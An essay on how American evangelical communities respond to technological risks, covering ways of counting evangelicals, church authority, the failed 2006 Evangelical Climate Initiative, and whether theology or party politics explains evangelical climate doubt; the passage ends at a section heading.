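# How religious communities come to take technological risks seriously

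## Who are evangelicals, and what does taking a technological risk seriously mean?

Christian leaders in the United States have argued in public over the teaching of evolution, embryonic stem cell research, fossil fuels and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of their members agree with them, some disagree, and some never hear of the arguments. Sociologists, political scientists and scholars of religion have studied how such views form and why they change. Most of their evidence on technological risk concerns American evangelical Protestants and climate change. Evolution is not a technology, but the long dispute over it affected how conservative Protestants regard scientists, so researchers often study attitudes to evolution and climate change together.

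Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion (being "born again") and the duty to share the faith. The word originally meant "of the gospel". As Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025) recounts, the preacher Billy Graham and his allies made it the name of an American movement in the mid-twentieth century because it was familiar and no one group had claimed it. It could cover Baptists, Presbyterians, Pentecostals and many others. Pollsters began using it in the 1970s, when the presidential candidate Jimmy Carter said he was born again. According to the sociologist Robert Wuthnow, many Americans learned the word from the polls and thought of themselves as evangelical only when asked at election time.

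Evangelicals have political weight out of proportion to their size. *Who are American evangelical Protestants and why do they matter* (Veldman, Wald and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on climate opinion, reported that white evangelicals were about 17% of the population but 46% of Republican voters in the 2016 presidential election.

### Counting evangelicals

Surveys identify evangelicals by belief, denomination or self-description. The usual belief test comes from the National Association of Evangelicals and Lifeway Research, a firm that polls for churches. Respondents count as evangelical if they strongly agree with four statements: that the Bible is their highest authority, that they must personally encourage others to trust Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty for their sins, and that only those who trust in him alone are saved.

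The denominational method classifies people by the church they name. Researchers sort Protestant churches into evangelical, mainline (the older and generally more liberal denominations) and Black Protestant, often with a coding scheme called RELTRAD. Veldman and colleagues found that this was the most common approach in climate research. The easiest method is self-description, in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent is a "born-again or evangelical" Christian.

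Earls, writing for Lifeway Research, set results from the three methods side by side. Stricter definitions shrink the group much further. The Barna Group, another Christian polling firm, uses a nine-part belief test. The narrowest figure in the table comes from *Conservative Protestantism and skepticism of scientists studying climate change*, by the sociologists Evans and Feng (2013).

| Who counts as evangelical | Share of US adults | Source |
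|---|---|---|
| Anyone who answers yes to "born-again or evangelical" | 34% (2018) | Earls |
| Members of evangelical denominations and churches | 25% (2014) | Earls |
| People who strongly agree with four belief statements | 18% (2020) | Earls |
| People who pass a nine-part belief test | 8% (2006) | Barna Group |
| People who attend a conservative Protestant church at least monthly and do not read the Bible literally | 6% (2006 and 2010) | Evans and Feng |

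The share of adults counted as evangelical depends on how the question is worded. Frank Newport's *The Thorny Challenge of Defining Evangelicals* reports that 27% of adults called themselves "born again" and only 12% "evangelical" when Gallup asked about the two separately. The standard question combines the two terms and allows only one answer. News stories then call everyone who said yes an evangelical, including people who would reject the label.

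Most studies find that evangelicals doubt climate change more than other Americans do, even after allowing for politics. Evans and Feng did not, and Veldman and colleagues cite their narrow definition of evangelicals as a reason for caution. Evans and Feng divided regular churchgoers in conservative Protestant denominations into those who take the Bible literally, word for word, whom they called fundamentalists (10% of the sample), and the rest, whom they called evangelicals (6%). Together the two groups make up 16%, close to what the four-statement test finds. The fundamentalists did not differ significantly from the comparison group either on whether scientists understand the causes of global warming, once the analysis took account of party, ideology, age and similar traits. So the small size of the "evangelical" group cannot fully explain the result. The comparison group may matter as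 much, because Evans and Feng compared churchgoers with people who had little or no religious involvement, while other studies compare evangelicals with everyone else.

The methods also identify different people as evangelical. In a survey published by Lifeway Research (2017), 45% of self-described evangelicals strongly agreed with the core beliefs, and 69% of those who held the beliefs used the label. Soler's *When we talk about evangelicals, who are we actually talking about?* compares self-description with denomination in a large election survey covering 2008 to 2024. It found that 48% of self-described evangelicals were also evangelical by denomination. Some of the others were Catholics, and some claimed no religion in particular. Black Americans made up 18% of the self-described group and 9% of the denominational one. The label puts some people off. Earls reports that only a quarter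 of African Americans who held all four beliefs called themselves evangelical, compared with 62% of whites.

The method researchers use to count evangelicals matters a great deal for the group's size and racial make-up, but less for its politics. Lifeway's researchers found that about two-thirds of evangelicals were Republicans whether they counted by belief or by self-description (Christianity Today, 2017). Soler found that 26% of self-described and 21% of denominational evangelicals voted Democratic in 2024.

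Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025), the most thorough recent count, puts evangelical Protestants at 23% of U.S. adults. Pew classifies people by denomination, or by how they describe themselves if their denomination is unclear. Christianity Today noted that 28% of these evangelicals are not white, half attend church weekly, and nearly a quarter never or almost never go. A pastor who warns about a technology in a sermon will rarely reach that last group. PRRI, a polling institute that specialises in religion, found that white evangelicals fell from 17% of Americans in 2013 to 13% in 2025.

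### Authority in a movement without a pope

Nobody can speak for all evangelicals. They commonly say that the Bible is their one authority. In *Inconsistent evangelicals* (2014), a Religion News Service interview, the historian Molly Worthen replied that if this were so, there would not be thousands of evangelical denominations with different ideas of doctrine and worship. She said that personal religious experience, the demands of reason and public life, and a traditional or literal reading of scripture all pull believers in different directions. She also rejected the common picture of congregations that obey a pastor's every command, and saw "a crisis of authority" instead. *Who Speaks for You?* (2010), a column in Leadership Journal, a magazine for evangelical pastors, came close to envying Catholics because they at least know who speaks for them, whether or not they agree.

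Much of the evangelical movement operates outside denominations. Christianity Today's *Parachurch* (1986) described a network of independent colleges, publishers, broadcasters, mission agencies and professional fellowships, and observed that the most committed evangelicals felt at least as much at home there as in their own denominations. Conservatives began building this network after they clashed with liberals inside the older Protestant churches in the 1920s. Its organisations don't need a bishop's approval, so anyone with donors and an audience can found one, and two of them can take opposite sides on the same question. The Christian Right, the politically conservative network of evangelical leaders, organisations and broadcasters, developed in this setting. Worthen attributes its success partly to leaders who were gifted communicators and builders of institutions, but insists that evangelicalism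 is broader than the Christian Right.

The Southern Baptist Convention shows how little formal power even a large denomination can have. It is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with 13.23 million members in 2023, yet its constitution disclaims any authority over local churches, now or in the future. Churches send representatives, called messengers, to an annual meeting that passes resolutions, including one on AI in 2023. The Convention's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, whereas a motion calls for action. According to the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings*, a resolution expresses only the views of the messengers at that meeting. About 12,800 messengers attended in 2023, roughly one for every thousand members.

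Richard Land, who ran the denomination's ethics agency for 25 years, wrote in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions bind no one's conscience but are a serious indicator of consensus at the time. David Sons, who chaired the committee that drafted the 2023 texts, told the meeting that the best resolutions "state Southern Baptist opinion and not shape" it, according to The Pathway (2023), a Missouri Baptist newspaper. If Sons is right, a resolution is better evidence of what active Baptists already think than a means of changing it. The Convention's one sanction is to sever its relationship with a church. In 2023 the messengers upheld the exclusion of several churches, including Saddleback Church in California, which had ordained women as pastors.

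Catholic authority, by contrast, runs from the top down. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a founding text of the modern Catholic Church, gives bishops the right to make laws for their people and to pass judgment on them. It also requires Catholics to give the pope's teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", even when he is not making one of the rare pronouncements that the Church considers infallible. A pope who addresses a technology in an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, can therefore expect a degree of deference that no Baptist president can demand.

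The bishops themselves have set limits on that claim. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a letter on nuclear weapons, the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) warned readers that not every statement in it had the same moral authority. In a later paragraph, reprinted in *Excerpts from The Challenge of Peace*, the bishops explained that the Church teaches with less force on technical means than on principles and ends. So a faithful Catholic could accept the letter's principles and dispute its advice on a particular weapon. Ordinary Catholics also don't all accept as much papal authority as the Church claims. Evans and Feng found that 61% of Catholics who attended Mass at least monthly thought it certainly or probably true that the pope is infallible under certain conditions.

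### Five things "taking seriously" can mean

People who say a religious group takes a risk seriously can mean any of five things: its members have heard of the risk, believe it is real, worry about it, support a policy against it, or organise, meaning they put in time, money or an institution's name.

A person can have some of these without the others. A churchgoer may read that AI could help someone build a biological weapon and find the report credible, yet not worry about it. Her neighbour may feel uneasy about AI without having a particular danger in mind, and back any law that slows it down. A pollster who asked only about worry would record the neighbour's unease but miss that the churchgoer finds the risk credible.

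Climate researchers can easily confuse the steps. Evans and Feng list five views that others have studied: that climate change exists, that humans cause it, that it is serious, that scientists agree about it, and that society should act. The first four mostly concern belief, and none of the five covers having heard of the problem or organising against it. Veldman and colleagues use "scepticism" for doubt about whether the climate is changing, whether humans are the cause, or whether the problem is serious. They also reproduce a 2014 index of climate "concern" that combines whether respondents think climate change is a crisis with whether they expect it to harm them personally, so someone in Ohio who fears for Bangladesh but feels safe at home scores lower than someone who fears for both places.

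Survey respondents can also take one step without another. Evans and Feng's fundamentalists were no less likely than the comparison group to say that scientists understand global warming, but they were less willing to give scientists influence over what to do about it. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant. Evans and Feng suspect that it reflects rivalry with scientists over public morality, which their survey did not measure.

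Organising needs far fewer people than the other steps. The Evangelical Environmental Network, an advocacy group founded in 1993, helped block an attempt to weaken the US Endangered Species Act in 1996. According to Veldman and colleagues, environmental activists were then a minority on the left of the evangelical world. A small, active group can affect a law even if most of their fellow believers don't share their concern, and opponents of a policy can organise just as well.

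### Cues, framing and group loyalty

Three ideas from the study of public opinion recur in explanations of how people get from one step to the next. An elite cue is a signal that followers take from a trusted leader about which position fits people like them. For example, a voter who has not read a ballot measure on hospital funding might vote yes because the nurses' union supports it. The union is the messenger, the person or body that delivers a message.

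Framing means presenting an issue in terms of one value or concern rather than another. A town council can promote the same lower speed limit as a way to protect schoolchildren or as a way to cut exhaust fumes, and each description may win over different residents.

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group. When rival football fans watch the same replay of a tackle, each side sincerely judges it in its own team's favour. Treating scientific questions the same way makes some sense, because one person's opinion of climate science has no effect on the climate, but an unwelcome opinion can make going to church uncomfortable.

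Even if scripture supplies a believer's values, those values may not settle what the believer thinks about a particular issue. Veldman and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that most citizens rely on leaders to connect their basic values to particular policies. Evans and Feng reason similarly that reading the Bible literally would make a person doubt a scientific claim only if someone at church taught that the two conflict, and the Bible makes no claims about climate change. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of white evangelical climate sceptics who gave a religious reason for their doubts rose and fell sharply. Doctrine does not change that fast, so the swings may reflect changes in what leaders were saying. Veldman and colleagues treat this only as a clue, because researchers had hardly begun to measure how religious leaders' messages affect climate opinion.

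The three are hard to separate in ordinary life. A radio preacher who calls a climate bill an attack on poor families at once gives a cue, chooses a frame and reminds listeners whose side they are on. To separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the frame, a researcher has to run an experiment, such as showing people the same text attributed to different speakers.

### Whom the evidence covers

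Nearly all of the quantitative research on evangelicals and climate change concerns white Americans. Yet by 2016 more than a third of self-described evangelicals were people of colour, as were half of those under 30. Veldman and colleagues found that hardly anyone had studied why evangelicals of colour accept climate science more readily than white evangelicals do. RELTRAD, a standard scheme for classifying religious affiliation, classifies many Black evangelicals as "Black Protestant", so studies of "evangelicals" that use it leave them out.

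There is even less evidence about other religions. Evans and Feng limited their discussion to Christianity because a national survey contains too few members of religious minorities to analyse, and they put the few Jewish respondents in a mixed category that they chose not to interpret. Evidence from outside the United States is also limited, though climate scepticism seems less entrenched among evangelicals there. A finding about how white evangelicals in Georgia responded to a message on climate change is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a Black Pentecostal church in Chicago, a Baptist church in Nigeria or a mosque in Michigan would respond to a warning about AI.

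## Why did the evangelical climate campaign of 2006 fail to win over most evangelicals?

Evangelicals began writing about the environment around the same time as other Americans. Francis Schaeffer, one of the movement's best-known thinkers, published *Pollution and the Death of Man* in 1970. Over the next two decades a small network, including the environmental scientist Calvin DeWitt, worked out a theology they called creation care, which holds that Christians have a duty to God to look after the natural world. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles 2015) traces how this little-known network came to lead a national campaign on climate change, and includes interviews with people on both sides.

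Outsiders helped create the Evangelical Environmental Network. In 1993 Catholic, Jewish and mainline Protestant bodies set up a joint environmental partnership. They found no obvious evangelical group to join it, so they invited Ron Sider and other sympathetic evangelicals to form one. Environmental foundations later gave the Network grants. In the 1996 fight over the Endangered Species Act, DeWitt called the law "the Noah's ark of our day", and the press loved the line. Funders concluded that a few evangelical spokespeople could shape a national debate. Bean and Teles think that was the wrong lesson, because votes in Congress had mostly followed predictable lines and a limit on fossil fuels would provoke more determined opponents than the Act had.

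Jim Ball, who became the Network's director in 2000, wanted it to take on climate change, but he thought evangelicals weren't ready. Most who cared about creation care had come to it through their own experience of nature, and it is harder to connect a commute with a distant drought than to see that a bird is dying out. So the Network set out to win over the heads of colleges, relief agencies and denominations, expecting their members to follow. Ball said the aim was to "borrow their relationship with their constituencies".

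For a while this went well. In 1999 the Network paid for a conference that the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), a fellowship of more than forty smaller denominations, officially sponsored. The NAE found the subject so awkward that the Network could not appear as a co-sponsor. In 2002 Ball drove a hybrid car from Austin, Texas, to Washington to promote a campaign called "What Would Jesus Drive?", which drew more than 4,000 press items. That summer, at a conference in Oxford, Sir John Houghton, a British climate scientist and evangelical, persuaded Richard Cizik, the NAE's chief lobbyist, who described the experience as a conversion. By June 2004 the Network was openly hosting a meeting of evangelical leaders at Sandy Cove with the NAE and the magazine Christianity Today. The leaders agreed to seek a consensus statement on climate change within twelve months, but they never reached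 one.

### What the "Call to Action" asked for

The Network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative in Washington on 8 February 2006, with money from the Hewlett and Energy Foundations. Eighty-six leaders had signed its statement, "Climate Change: An Evangelical Call to Action". They included Rick Warren, who wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*; Duane Litfin, president of Wheaton College; and Joel Hunter, whose Florida church had over 20,000 members. Washington Monthly's *God and Climate* (2006) lists their four claims: that humans are changing the climate, that the consequences will hit the poor hardest, that Christian morality demands a response, and that action is urgent. Many signatories admitted in the preamble that they had needed "considerable convincing".

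They also called on the government to limit carbon dioxide emissions by law, as Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) reported. At a June 2007 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming* (2011), Ball asked for a mandatory cut of 80% from 2000 levels by 2050. He favoured cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the limit, and he wanted Congress to protect poor households from higher energy bills. Ball told the senators that people had framed the issue wrongly. He called global warming "the major relief and development problem of the 21st century", and said this was why the heads of several Christian aid agencies had signed.

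Ball also had a poll, conducted by Ellison Research in September 2005, in which 63% of evangelicals agreed that the country must start to address global warming immediately and 51% wanted action even at a high economic cost. The Initiative published these figures to help its own cause, and respondents did not commit to anything by agreeing. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that most evangelicals opposed action from the start.

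### The Cornwall Alliance's reasons

The leading opponent was Calvin Beisner, a theology professor. Since the 1980s he had argued, often against Sider, that free markets lift people out of poverty better than government programmes. In 2000 the Acton Institute, a think tank that combines religion with free-market economics, collected 1,500 signatures for the Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship. Beisner started his own network in autumn 2005, with help from the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, a group that had opposed environmentalism for twenty years. He first called it the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance and soon renamed it the Cornwall Alliance.

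Scholars at the Cornwall Alliance held that the case for alarm about the climate failed "the tests of theology, science and economics", Baptist Press reported when the group released a 76-page paper in December 2009. They argued from Genesis that God gave humans rule over the earth, and that people made in God's image can add to its abundance as well as pollute it. Wayne Grudem, a Bible professor, said in Christianity Today's *Cool on Climate Change* (2006) that he thought it very unlikely that God had set up the earth so that good and necessary human activities would destroy it.

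Their economic argument was that a clean environment costs money, so countries clean up as they grow richer. They concluded that expensive energy would keep poor countries poor, causing early deaths there. As an alternative, the Alliance's 16-point programme, summarised in Baptist Press' *Cornwall Alliance issues climate change agenda*, urged governments to concentrate on "firmly established risks" and on measures with proven benefits.

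The economic argument is the strongest. Ball accepted that a badly designed cap would hurt the poor, and he cited a Congressional Budget Office report showing that poor households could gain or lose, depending on how the government used the money from permits. But people can accept this argument without doubting the science. Russell Moore, then a dean at a Southern Baptist seminary, came close to making only this argument at the 2007 hearing. He said that Southern Baptists did not deny that the climate was changing, or even that people might be causing some of the change. They objected to tying Bible verses to a particular law when nobody yet knew how it would affect the world's poor. Moore also worried that climate policy would bring population control with it.

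Grudem's argument is weaker, because nobody can work out from a belief that God designed the earth well how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm it. His argument would also seem to make it unlikely that people could damage the ozone layer, yet they did, with the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. The Alliance was wrong about the science. In 2007 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the probability that humans had caused most of the previous fifty years' warming at 90% or more, and the evidence has grown stronger since.

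Beisner was open about the politics too. He told Brown (2006), in *Environmental Conflict Among Evangelicals*, that evangelicals' ability to speak with one voice and the strength of their support for conservative candidates were both at stake in the dispute. He observed that people's views on climate change tended to divide along the same lines as their views on abortion and the economy.

### Letters, telephone calls and Richard Cizik

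The campaign lost its most important institution, the NAE, before it began. In January 2006 Beisner's alliance published a letter asking the NAE to take no position on global warming, and leaders of its member denominations received phone calls with the same message. A week before the launch, the NAE announced that it would not take a stance. Cizik's name was also missing from the "Call to Action". Bean and Teles write that he withdrew it in response to the letter, while Brown reports that Cizik had declined to sign, to avoid implying a consensus that the NAE did not have.

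By July the opponents had their own paper, with 130 endorsements, according to Religion & Liberty Online's *An Evangelical Response to Global Warming*. They did not need to persuade many people because, as Peter Illyn, a pastor who organised environmental groups at Christian colleges, told Bean and Teles, they "just have to create a debate". A busy pastor who saw experts disagreeing would decide that it was not his battle and work on something else, such as digging a well in Africa.

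Cizik became the main target. In May 2006 Vanity Fair published a portrait of him apparently walking on water. James Dobson, the founder of the ministry Focus on the Family, told a radio audience of millions that evangelicals who took up the issue would divide the movement and destroy the US economy. At the 2007 hearing Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma pointed to the portrait and called the courting of evangelicals an attempt to "divide and conquer" them. Dobson and others wrote that year to urge the NAE's trustees to seek Cizik's resignation, but the trustees refused. The immediate cause of his departure in December 2008 was an interview in which he said he was open to civil unions for same-sex couples, though two years of attacks over climate change had probably left him with fewer defenders.

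None of the well-known pastors who had signed the "Call to Action" publicly criticised Dobson. Ball told the Senate that by June 2007 only three signatories had asked to have their names removed, while twenty people had joined. The remaining signatories mostly kept quiet.

Barrett Duke, the policy director of the Southern Baptists' ethics agency, has described how he went from undecided to opposed. He heard Houghton speak at Sandy Cove and came away with a stack of books. He then met Beisner at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Beisner raised doubts about the temperature data and the role of the sun. Duke worried most about the remedy, which he thought would cost trillions of dollars and eliminate millions of jobs. By 2006 he had concluded that humans were not causing the warming. Duke also told Bean and Teles that Cizik alarmed economic conservatives more than religious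 ones, and that the economic conservatives complained about him at their policy lunches in Washington. This is good evidence that business-minded allies pushed for the backlash, because Duke was on the winning side and had no obvious reason to play down his own movement's part.

The pressure reached younger Southern Baptists too. In March 2008 the writer Jonathan Merritt published a Southern Baptist declaration on the environment and climate change. Its signatories included Frank Page and Johnny Hunt, who both served as president of the Southern Baptist Convention. Merritt recalled that shortly before the launch, someone from the ethics agency phoned to warn him that if he went ahead, its head, Richard Land, would email every Southern Baptist to dispute his right to speak for them. The declaration was not official, and Veldman and colleagues describe it as more equivocal than the "Call to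 Action". But news coverage gave the impression that Southern Baptists in general were also becoming environmentalists.

### What Christian radio taught

Robin Veldman, a scholar of religion who studied evangelical climate sceptics, said in an interview with Crews (2019), *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, that leaders of the Christian Right first worked against the campaign behind the scenes. In her account, the 2008 declaration led them to go public. Once Southern Baptists seemed to be joining the campaign, these leaders began to question climate science on their own radio and television programmes, many of which already discussed the news from a Christian viewpoint.

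She thinks they had several motives. The climate campaign drew attention away from abortion and gay marriage. Warren, Hunter and others were calling for a less politicised evangelicalism, and reporters took the Initiative as a sign that the old guard was losing control. Republican allies in industry also wanted the movement stopped.

According to Veldman, Christian broadcasters cast doubt on the science and on campaigners' motives rather than announcing that the Bible settled the matter. They sometimes suggested that those motives were anti-Christian. Their listeners learned that scepticism was the proper view for a Bible-believing Christian. Conservative evangelicals also heard doubt from secular programmes, so Veldman says they received a "double dose". Veldman's *Christian Nationalists and Climate Skepticism* (2021) cites research on the secular programmes, which found that Republican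 concern about climate change fell when the radio host Rush Limbaugh spent more time disparaging it.

Her interviews give some support to the idea that evangelicals had to learn this doubt. The people she met in 2011 and 2012 accepted mainstream science on many subjects and rejected it on a few, mainly evolution. None of them brought up the Evangelical Climate Initiative, although Ball had estimated that its message reached more than 30 million Americans. But recordings and interviews show only what broadcasters said and what listeners later believed, not how many listeners changed their minds, because people also choose programmes that suit the views they already hold.

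In June 2010 the Cornwall Alliance released *Resisting the Green Dragon*, a video with materials for congregations, in which well-known Christian Right figures warned that environmentalism threatened the faith. This was the most openly religious attack of the dispute, and it came after most of the change in public opinion.

### Would most evangelicals have turned away anyway?

Between 2007 and 2009 the share of Republicans who accepted climate science fell by 27 points, according to research that Veldman and colleagues cite. As late as 2008 the prominent Republicans John McCain, Newt Gingrich and Lindsey Graham had supported climate legislation. After Barack Obama became president, conservative think tanks and broadcasters campaigned for Republicans to refuse all cooperation with him. The Tea Party, a new movement against taxes and government spending, threatened to run candidates against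 Republicans who cooperated. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill with eight Republican votes. Graham worked on a Senate version with the Democrat John Kerry, but said in the summer of 2010 that the science no longer persuaded him. The Senate gave up on the bill that July.

One explanation for the Initiative's failure is that its leaders had moved ahead of their members on climate change. The scholar Katharine Wilkinson interviewed signatories and found few willing to do much beyond signing. Andy Crouch, an editor at Christianity Today, described himself to her as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". At Hunter's church, the assistant pastor who ran the creation care programme avoided the subject of climate change for fear of putting people off. Alexis Chase, an Episcopal priest in Georgia, worked with Southern Baptist churches on their energy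 bills and never saw the Network's ideas reach a congregation.

Ball had wanted to build support in local churches, and estimated that connecting them to a policy fight would take three to five years, but foundations preferred to fund work on a particular bill. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund later called the support for evangelicals "much more of a tactical play" than an investment in institutions.

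Thin support explains why the signatories went quiet when Dobson attacked, but not why he attacked or why doubt spread among people who had told Ellison Research that they wanted action. The organised opposition matters more in explaining those. The letters and calls to the NAE came in early 2006, when a Republican was president and leading Republicans still favoured climate laws. Duke dates the worried conversations among conservatives to 2004 and 2005. The party's later turn against climate laws therefore cannot have caused the first attacks, though the same economic interests lay behind both.

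The Republican Party's shift on climate change is still the best explanation for how far opinion fell. Most Republican voters were not white evangelicals, so a 27-point drop among all Republicans must have included many people who never listened to Christian radio. Evangelicals would probably have moved a long way with their party even if Beisner had kept to teaching. The Christian Right added a religious reason to do so, which may be why evangelicals usually remain more doubtful about climate change than other people with similar politics.

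Bean and Teles think a strong following among Southern Baptists might have kept the ethics agency neutral, but better messaging would not have. Two episodes suggest that the campaign's proposed remedy and its alliances put people off more than concern for the environment did. In June 2010, the month of *Resisting the Green Dragon*, the Southern Baptist Convention responded to the BP oil spill with a resolution that industries answer to "higher standards than to profit alone", as Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Criticize Oil Companies, DADT* (2010) reported. The resolution also asked government and business to work together to prevent another spill. In Georgia, members of five Southern Baptist churches called their electricity cooperative to oppose three new coal plants after Chase's organisation had taught them how to save energy at home, and partly as a result the developers dropped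 two of the plants. Nobody had asked the callers to take a position on climate change. Both cases are small, and neither required anyone to support a national limit on carbon.

### What evangelical climate groups have done since

The Evangelical Environmental Network survived. Mitch Hescox, who succeeded Ball, said that its great mistake had been to neglect local congregations, and he began to bargain harder with foundations over strategy. Two veterans of the Initiative started Flourish, a group that tried to separate creation care from legislation. The NAE never endorsed the "Call to Action" but did publish a report on climate change and the poor. The biologist Dorothy Boorse described that report to fellow ecologists in *Loving the least of these* (Boorse, 2015). Young Evangelicals for Climate Action adopted Illyn's approach of recruiting students, and by 2019 its organisers counted more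 than 10,000 young evangelicals who had taken at least one action with them. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical, has lectured widely to churches.

The Evangelical Climate Initiative seems to have faded away. In May 2020 its home page, *Climate Change an Evangelical Call To Action*, still claimed more than 300 senior leaders but also thanked a "partner" that advertised Swedish concrete houses.

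Veldman told Crews in 2019 that the newer groups still faced a difficult task, because evangelical and conservative media had both leaned towards climate scepticism for over a decade. These groups have not changed how Republicans vote in Congress either. The major climate law passed in 2022 relied on clean energy subsidies and set no cap on carbon. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back much of it.

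## How far do theology, end-times belief and politics explain evangelical doubt about climate change?

Evangelicals are usually more doubtful about climate change than other Americans with similar politics, and scholars have often looked for the reason in evangelical theology. Some suspect the cause is the belief that God gave humans dominion over nature, while others point to a preference for changing individuals over changing society, or to the expectation that the world will soon end. The rival explanation is that evangelicals doubt climate science mainly because most of them are Republicans.

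Pew Research Center's *Religion and views on the environment* reports that 28% of evangelical Protestants think the earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity, compared with 48% of all adults. The figure was 29% for Latter-day Saints (Mormons), 60% for Muslims, 65% for Jews and 83% for atheists. Branch's *Majorities in all religious groups acknowledge Earth is warming, new survey shows* reports that 36,908 adults answered the survey between July 2023 and March 2024.

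PRRI's *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* (2023) found that 31% of white evangelicals and 61% of all Americans think climate change is mostly caused by humans. Its national figure differs so much from Pew's partly because a fifth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while PRRI recorded hardly anyone as undecided. Evangelicals are far below average in both surveys. The share of white evangelicals who call climate change a crisis fell from 13% in 2014 to 8% in 2023, while the share among Americans with no religion rose from 33% to 43%.

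### Party and ideology

Party is the best single predictor of an American's view of climate change. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed warming mostly on human activity, counting independents who lean towards each party. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey on the question since 2016. Among Republicans, 31% of moderates and liberals held this view, compared with 14% of conservatives. Many Republicans accept that the earth is warming but dispute the cause. In autumn 2025, 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures, according to Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025).

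Education does not close the partisan gap on climate change. Kennedy and Pula found that 63% of Democrats with a high school diploma or less accepted that humans are causing it, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the figure was about one in five at every level of schooling, and the most educated were the most likely to attribute climate change to natural patterns. If doubt came simply from unfamiliarity with the science, more schooling should reduce it in both parties. Identity-protective cognition fits these figures better.

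Alper (2022), in *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment*, surveyed 10,156 adults and concluded that political party, rather than religion, was the main driver of opinion. Alper told Grist that within each religious group, including evangelicals, Republicans were far less likely than Democrats to call climate change a serious problem.

That still leaves open whether religion adds anything. Most evangelicals are Republicans, so comparing evangelicals with everyone else mixes the effect of religion with the effect of party. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing evangelicals with other people of the same party. This is what they mean when they say that religion does or does not predict doubt "after politics is accounted for". For example, in two invented towns, 80% of evangelicals and 40% of other residents are Republicans, and everybody else is a Democrat.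 The table gives the share of each group who doubt that humans are warming the climate.

| | Evangelicals | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton: Republicans | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Ashton: Democrats | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| **Ashton: everyone** | **50%** | **30%** | **20 points** |
| Barton: Republicans | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Barton: Democrats | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| **Barton: everyone** | **60%** | **30%** | **30 points** |

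Ashton's evangelicals are 20 points more doubtful than their neighbours only because more of them are Republicans. Within each party, evangelicals and their neighbours are equally doubtful. In Barton, party accounts for 20 points of a 30-point gap, and a gap of 10 points remains within each party.

In the studies that Veldman and colleagues reviewed, politics generally had a stronger effect than religion on evangelicals' views of climate change. Among people with similar politics, the difference between the more and less religious varies. Kilburn (2014) found that highly religious "strong" Republicans were more than twice as likely as less religious ones to doubt that humans cause climate change. Arbuckle (2017) found that evangelicals across the political spectrum cared less about climate change than others who shared their ideology, and that the difference was largest among liberals. This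 may be because conservatives who never go to church already care so little that religion cannot lower their concern much further.

A gap like Barton's is only a rough measure of religion's influence. It may be too large, because "Republican" covers both moderates and committed activists. If evangelical Republicans are more conservative than other Republicans, part of the gap reflects political differences that the survey measured too crudely. The gap may also be too small, because some people became Republicans through their church, and adjusting for party then removes part of religion's influence.

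Veldman and colleagues think this second problem is serious because the climate studies they reviewed all used recent data. Religion looks like a minor influence over a few years but a much larger one over several decades, because religious concerns helped draw white evangelicals into the Republican Party from the late 1970s. Evangelical leaders then adopted many of the party's other positions. Businessmen had made this shift easier. After the Second World War, J. Howard Pew, the chief executive of Sun Oil, ran a national campaign to link Christian faith with free markets, and he later helped fund both Billy Graham's revivals and Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign.

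### Dominion over nature

In 1967 the historian Lynn White Jr. argued that Christianity had taught the West that God made nature for people to exploit. The text usually cited for this idea is the passage in Genesis where God gives humans dominion over other creatures. Social scientists began testing White's argument with surveys in the 1980s and later used it to explain why evangelicals doubt climate change.

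Surveys give little support to the idea that belief in dominion over nature crowds out care for the earth. Pew Research Center found that only 3% of Americans claim the right to use nature and deny any duty to protect it. Among evangelicals, 81% said that God gave humans both the right to use the earth and a duty to care for it. The scholar Katharine Wilkinson also found the argument that dominion justifies exploiting nature conspicuously absent from her interviews with evangelicals. Other interviewers met people who put human needs before nature's but still felt responsible for the environment, though not for the climate.

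White's argument also does not explain why evangelicals differ from their secular neighbours, because he thought Christian ideas had shaped everyone in Western societies. Veldman and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a link on a shorter timescale, such as a pastor or an organisation that persuades people to connect the verse with climate change. The Cornwall Alliance tried to persuade churchgoers to make this connection, but how many it persuaded is unknown.

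There is more evidence for another explanation, the belief that God controls the climate. Alper asked people who thought climate change was not too serious a problem, or no problem at all, which statements on a list described their view. This group included 38% of evangelicals. Of all evangelicals, 29% said in response that God is in control of the climate, 34% that there are much bigger problems in the world, and 15% that climate change is not happening. The 29% figure probably overstates how much this belief affects people's reasoning, since believers can readily agree with a pious statement they would never have brought up themselves.

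### Individual over collective solutions

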